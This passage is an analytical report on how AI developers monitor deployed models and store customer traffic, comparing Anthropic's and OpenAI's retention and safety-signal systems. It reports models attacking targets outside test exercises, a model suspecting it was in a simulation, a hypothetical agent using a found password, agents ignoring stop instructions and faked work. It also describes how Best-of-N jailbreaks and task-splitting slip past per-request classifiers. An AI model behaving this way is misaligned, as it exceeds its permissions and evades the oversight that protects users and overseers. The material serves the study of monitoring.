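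OpenAI also notes that replaying an incident doesn't always reproduce the misbehavior, partly because of randomness and partly because the team can't reconstruct the original conditions perfectly. One clean replay is therefore poor evidence of a fix. If the original model repeats a harmful action in 30% of replays, it will pass one replay 70% of the time but ten in a row only about 3% of the time, so ten clean replays are much stronger evidence.

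A test that closely follows one incident may also miss similar failures. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity exercise, the company built a test around very hard hacking tasks and planted an easier target outside the permitted area. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra a different exercise, modeled on cases in which AI systems had attacked public software projects. All the targets were simulated, and the rules didn't mention the internet. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra targeted projects outside the exercise, for example by writing malicious code as a contribution to them. When the rules prohibited internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so it is hard to know what it would have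 done in a real one.

A developer can also try to estimate the rate of a rare failure without waiting for one to occur. Pernice and Aranguri use a second version of the model with less safety training, in which the harmful behavior is common. They blend the scores that the two versions give to each possible next word, and use the blends to estimate the safer version's rate. On Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, this took 30 times fewer runs than waiting for failures. Outside testers would find the method harder to use on commercial models, because usually only the developer has the less safe version.

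## Keeping all traffic for a month or receiving only a signal

Random samples and replays both need the text of ordinary conversations, which providers don't keep for business customers with zero data retention. In June 2026, Anthropic stopped allowing zero data retention for its most capable models and began requiring that all their traffic be stored for a month. OpenAI responded in August with a system that leaves the text with the customer and sends OpenAI only a safety signal, a short notice of the problem's type and severity. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic announced a similar system.

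The two companies argued mostly about how to catch attackers. But the text can also show how the model behaved, and under the newer systems the developer no longer holds that text.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic calls these models Covered Models. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, they are substantially better than earlier models in areas such as programming and hacking, which makes misuse more dangerous. The first two, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, date from 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is on general sale, while Mythos is available only to approved partners. Anthropic added version 5.1 of both on 31 August and version 5.2 on 9 November.

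The rule requires storing every prompt and response for at least 30 days. It made no difference to most customers, because Anthropic already kept their API text for up to 30 days. Customers with zero data retention could keep that arrangement for older Claude models, but had to turn on storage in a workspace, a separate area of their account, before using Fable there. A bank could therefore run an older model on its clients' records and Fable on work it considered less sensitive.

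According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, this text stays with Amazon rather than Anthropic if the customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, and with Google if they use Google's cloud.

The main reason Anthropic gives for the rule is that some attacks can be detected only by comparing many requests. One is Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. If each variation has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who sends 300 has a 95% chance of at least one success. A classifier that scores each request and then discards it may flag none of them, because each may fall just below the threshold, but the attack would be obvious to anyone who could compare all 300.

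Anthropic also mentions state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, where the individual steps may not be suspicious. In September it added stolen logins to its examples. A thief using a bank employee's account looks like the employee until someone compares the thief's requests with the employee's usual ones.

### Who can read the stored text, and what happens after day 30

By default, no one at Anthropic can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can get access through a controlled procedure. Anthropic gives an automated flag as an example of a reason for access, so there may be others. Anthropic records every access in a log that the reviewers cannot change or suppress. Some customers can also get their own record of who has opened their data, which is more reassuring than a log that only Anthropic reads.

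Anthropic also says it won't use the rule to collect training data. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission and promises it never will.

Software deletes the text after 30 days, with exceptions that Anthropic describes in two ways. Its page on retention practices exempts text that its automated systems have flagged, while its list of Covered Models exempts text that is "subject to a safety investigation". Both also exempt text that the law requires the company to keep. A flag is much easier to trigger than an investigation, and most flags can be wrong. Under the broader wording, Anthropic could keep a law firm's harmless memo about a client's computer security for up to two years if its systems flagged it, following its general rule for flagged text.

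### What OpenAI offered instead

When OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August, it agreed with Anthropic that checking one request at a time was no longer enough. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that it needs some context over time to detect risks, but not access to sensitive customer data. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes requests that each look like ordinary research but together could reveal an attempted cyberattack.

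The consultancy Convective summarized OpenAI's setup guide in Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. Together with OpenAI's announcement, its summary gives the following sequence:

1. A safety classifier refers an interaction for a closer look, or a sampling rule picks it.
2. OpenAI's system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not delete it sooner.
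3. OpenAI keeps an index entry that shows where the record is, but no copy of it.
4. Automated systems examine related interactions together.
5. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity. The customer receives the full alert and can look up the conversation.

The first step may be weak against attacks in which each request looks harmless, because the classifier may refer none of them and only the sampling rule would save any. OpenAI hasn't published the sampling rate, but a rate of one request in 20 would save about two requests from a 40-request attack. OpenAI may refer interactions on much weaker suspicion than it needs for a flag, which would help.

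OpenAI also has two arrangements in which it stores the text itself. Under Private Retention, formerly called Eyes Off, it can notify a particular customer in writing that certain models are no longer available with zero data retention. It then keeps that customer's content in encrypted logs on its own servers, and its staff are barred from reading the logs unless the law requires it. The only condition OpenAI's documentation sets for imposing this is advance notice. In August, OpenAI described a version of this storage in which customers would control the encryption keys, but the documentation doesn't specify who controls them now. Customer control would protect the text better than a promise not to read it, because OpenAI's staff would be unable to read it.

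Safety Retention, the other arrangement, is closer to an ordinary trust-and-safety exception. It covers only flagged content and, unlike Private Retention, can be justified only by a severe risk.

Both arrangements cover only three of the API's interfaces. OpenAI's separate interface for agents isn't eligible for any form of zero data retention, so OpenAI logs traffic there for up to 30 days by default. But many companies run agents through the ordinary interfaces, where they can get zero data retention.

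### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September, after working on it with more than 100 customers, including some of the largest American banks. The customer stores its activity data in its own cloud account, and Anthropic's automated systems analyze a rolling window of it for stolen logins and signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons.

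When the systems find something, they create a record for the customer called a Safety Case. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that the record contains no prompts or responses and the customer's security team can load it into the software it already uses for other alerts. Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's can read the conversations, and Anthropic does not train models or classifiers on them.

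Customers with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards choose separately whether to store the data themselves, whether to hold the encryption keys and whether to have fully automated review. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the customer's cloud provider bills for storing and moving the data.

Amazon runs the safeguards on Bedrock, Google runs them on its managed service, and the data never leaves that company's environment. If an attacker spread a campaign across Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and Anthropic's own platform, each company would have only part of the pattern. Anthropic's June rule had the same gap, since Amazon and Google kept the stored text under that rule too.

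### What customers objected to

Anthropic reports that customers generally understood why it wanted to store data, but that many, especially in regulated industries, could not use models that required storage. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributes this to privacy frameworks and the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The GDPR allows a supplier to hold personal data for 30 days if the company has a lawful reason and a suitable contract. Additional rules and contracts were probably the bigger obstacle.

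Some of the objections were about storage, because a bank that lets another company hold its data may have to notify its own clients, update their contracts and audit the new holder. Anthropic responded by letting customers store the data in a cloud account they already had, under their own access rules. The CX Today headline overstates the change, because the customer still has to store the data and let software monitor it. The Stack more accurately described the change as control over how and where the data is stored.

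Other customers told Anthropic that only their own employees could review flags, because strict rules govern who may see privileged legal documents, drug-safety reports or nonpublic financial information. Anthropic accepted this, although it wrote in the same announcement that human review of flags is useful for confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms.

That work now falls to the customer. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, a regulated firm's security team has to staff the queue of alerts. Many of the alerts may be false, but the share is probably smaller than with a classifier that scores single requests, because a pattern across many requests is stronger evidence than one score. Anthropic's announcement does not give the share of false alerts.

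Customers may also ask how they can verify that only software reads their text. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, an OpenAI engineer who works on private infrastructure, discusses two technologies that could help. Confidential computing runs a program in a sealed part of a machine that the operator can't look into, and remote attestation proves to an outsider which program is running there. Tetali lists trust boundaries, appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining difficulties. Updates are difficult because customers would have to check each new version of the monitoring program.

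### How far both systems had got by December

OpenAI began phasing in Private Safety Processing on 22 September, according to Convective. By November, OpenAI's API documentation listed the system as an option for customers with zero data retention who set up their own storage. Customers also need the company's approval and must meet extra technical requirements, so the system is not a default.

OpenAI had promised a technical white paper for September. Its documentation now refers to the paper's Appendix A for details of Private Retention, so the paper exists, but a public copy was hard to find in early December. Anthropic has also become less forthcoming. Before Fable 5.1, its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* referred readers to a white paper on the threats the company had in mind and its privacy controls, but the later version does not.

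Anthropic's system arrived about two months after OpenAI's. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on 23 November that business customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers. A day later, Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026) reported that the first customers had the system. It is in public beta for eligible organizations on Anthropic's platform, Amazon's cloud and Google's, with Microsoft's to follow.

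In the meantime, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with zero data retention for their own internal applications. Its classifiers still check each request as it arrives, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement at any time. For several months, it has accepted for these customers the blind spot its June rule was meant to remove.

### Does the provider have to hold the text?

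Anthropic's case for the June rule can be set out as an argument with three premises:

1. Some serious harm shows only when someone compares many requests.
2. Comparing them requires a store of earlier requests.
3. The provider has to hold that store.
4. So the provider must keep all traffic for a time, even from customers who want none of it kept.

Neither company disputes that some harm is visible only across multiple requests, and there is good evidence for this. The spies who used Claude in 2025 split their work into small tasks that looked routine. Pogorelec describes a newer operation against roughly 50 organizations, in which an agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen logins from one session to the next. A check on any single session would have missed most of this.

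A system can detect behavior over time only if it keeps some information over time, as Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). That information need not include the text of requests. To catch Best-of-N jailbreaking, a provider could count how often an account's requests score just below the threshold. Scores alone would be much less useful against the spies, whose individual tasks might all score close to zero. Detecting them requires the text or at least a good summary of it, and a summary can leave out a detail that later turns out to matter.

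The weakest premise is that the provider must store the traffic itself. Neither Private Safety Processing nor Enterprise Frontier Safeguards requires this, because software can read text in someone else's storage. Anthropic now describes its system as combining the privacy of zero data retention with state-of-the-art detection of misuse. If that is right, the June rule was only one way to get that detection, and not the best one for customers who can run their own storage.

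Anthropic could reasonably defend the June rule as a stopgap. It was releasing a much more capable model and had no alternative ready, so storing traffic for a month was the cautious choice. The temporary exemption weakens that defense. Anthropic could reply that large, well-known banks are unlikely to be spies, but stolen logins are at least as much a danger for them as for anyone else.

OpenAI reserves the right to impose Safety Retention on a customer, which implies that it still thinks a provider sometimes needs the text. Alerting the customer works if the culprit is a thief or a rogue employee. But if the customer is itself a front for criminals, the alert goes to them, and they have no reason to share the evidence. Both companies reduce this risk by approving customers first, and OpenAI can still act on the category and severity it receives.

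In August, Gogia said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate the case, while OpenAI wanted to hold the alert and leave the case with the customer. A week later, Anthropic moved most of the way to OpenAI's position.

### What the developer has left after a flag

The arrangements differ a good deal in what they leave the developer after an automated system has flagged something.

| Arrangement | Who stores the text | What the provider has after a flag |
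|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, standard rule for Covered Models | Anthropic, or Amazon or Google on their clouds | Full text, which approved reviewers can read |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI, flagged text only | Full text of what the classifiers marked |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | OpenAI | Encrypted text that staff may not read, plus category and severity |
| OpenAI, zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer | Category and severity, plus an index entry |
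| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with every option on | The customer | No readable text; the customer receives the Safety Case |

Suppose a bank employee asks an agent to find out why two sets of accounts don't match. The agent can't open one of them, finds a colleague's password in an old file and uses it. The monitor raises a high-severity alert for unauthorized access.

With the full text, a reviewer can see that the employee never asked for this and can read what the agent wrote just before it used the password. The developer can then give the same task to a newer model and search other stored conversations for agents that did something similar. With only the category and severity, the developer can't tell whether the employee told the agent to do it, a thief was using the employee's login, or the agent did it on its own. Suspending the account is sensible in the first two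 cases, but in the third the account holder has done nothing wrong and the suspension doesn't fix the model.

The bank could work out which explanation is right, because it has the conversation. OpenAI invites customers to share information to appeal, clarify legitimate activity or help investigate verified abuse. Reporting a fault in the model isn't on that list, though a customer could presumably do it anyway. The developer would then get another selected and probably small sample, limited to cases in which the bank's staff read the alert carefully, recognized the fault and got permission to send a confidential conversation outside the bank.

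A signal is even less useful for finding failures that nobody expected, because someone has to define its categories in advance. OpenAI found calculator hacking by examining full replies, and no monitor would have had a category for it before anyone had noticed it. Anthropic could search for further break-ins during its tests only because it had the transcripts, rather than just a list of categories and severities.

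Signals also give the developer little help in improving the monitor. If a bank closes an alert as false, the developer may never find out. Anthropic has also ruled out training classifiers on data under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, so it will have to improve them with examples from other customers, whose work may be quite different from a bank's.

The developer could recover some of the lost evidence without seeing the text. Both new systems already run the provider's software on conversations that its staff can't read. That software could also, for example, grade a random sample for faked work and return only the totals, which the developer could use to estimate how common the problem is. The customer's staff would have to read some of the conversations to check the grades, since nobody else could. The customer would also have to agree to this extra use, because it signed up only for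 misuse detection. Neither company has announced anything like this.

The June rule preserves much better evidence. It covers all traffic, so Anthropic has a month to draw a random sample, which flagged conversations can't replace. Anthropic keeps the text "to support our safety work", a phrase broad enough to include checking how the model behaved. But the reasons it gave for the rule in June all concern attackers, and it hasn't described using the text for such a sample. OpenAI couldn't draw one from the text it keeps under Safety Retention, which includes only what its classifiers have picked out.

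### Agents as a reason for monitoring

Since then, both companies have also cited the model's own conduct as a reason for monitoring. Anthropic's September announcement refers to "autonomous misbehavior" as well as misuse, and to agents acting destructively on their own. Between the June rule and that announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real companies' systems during tests, which may well explain the addition.

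The monitoring is still aimed mostly at misuse. The signals Anthropic listed in September were attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen logins. According to Pogorelec, the system can also catch agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. That kind of misbehavior looks most like an attack, and an agent that uses legitimate permissions to delete the wrong files would be much harder to spot.

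OpenAI gives the example of an agent that keeps acting after the user has told it to stop. To fix this, a developer would want to know how the user worded the instruction, whether it reached the agent while a command was still running, and whether the agent misunderstood it or ignored it. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI would learn none of this unless the customer chose to share the conversation.
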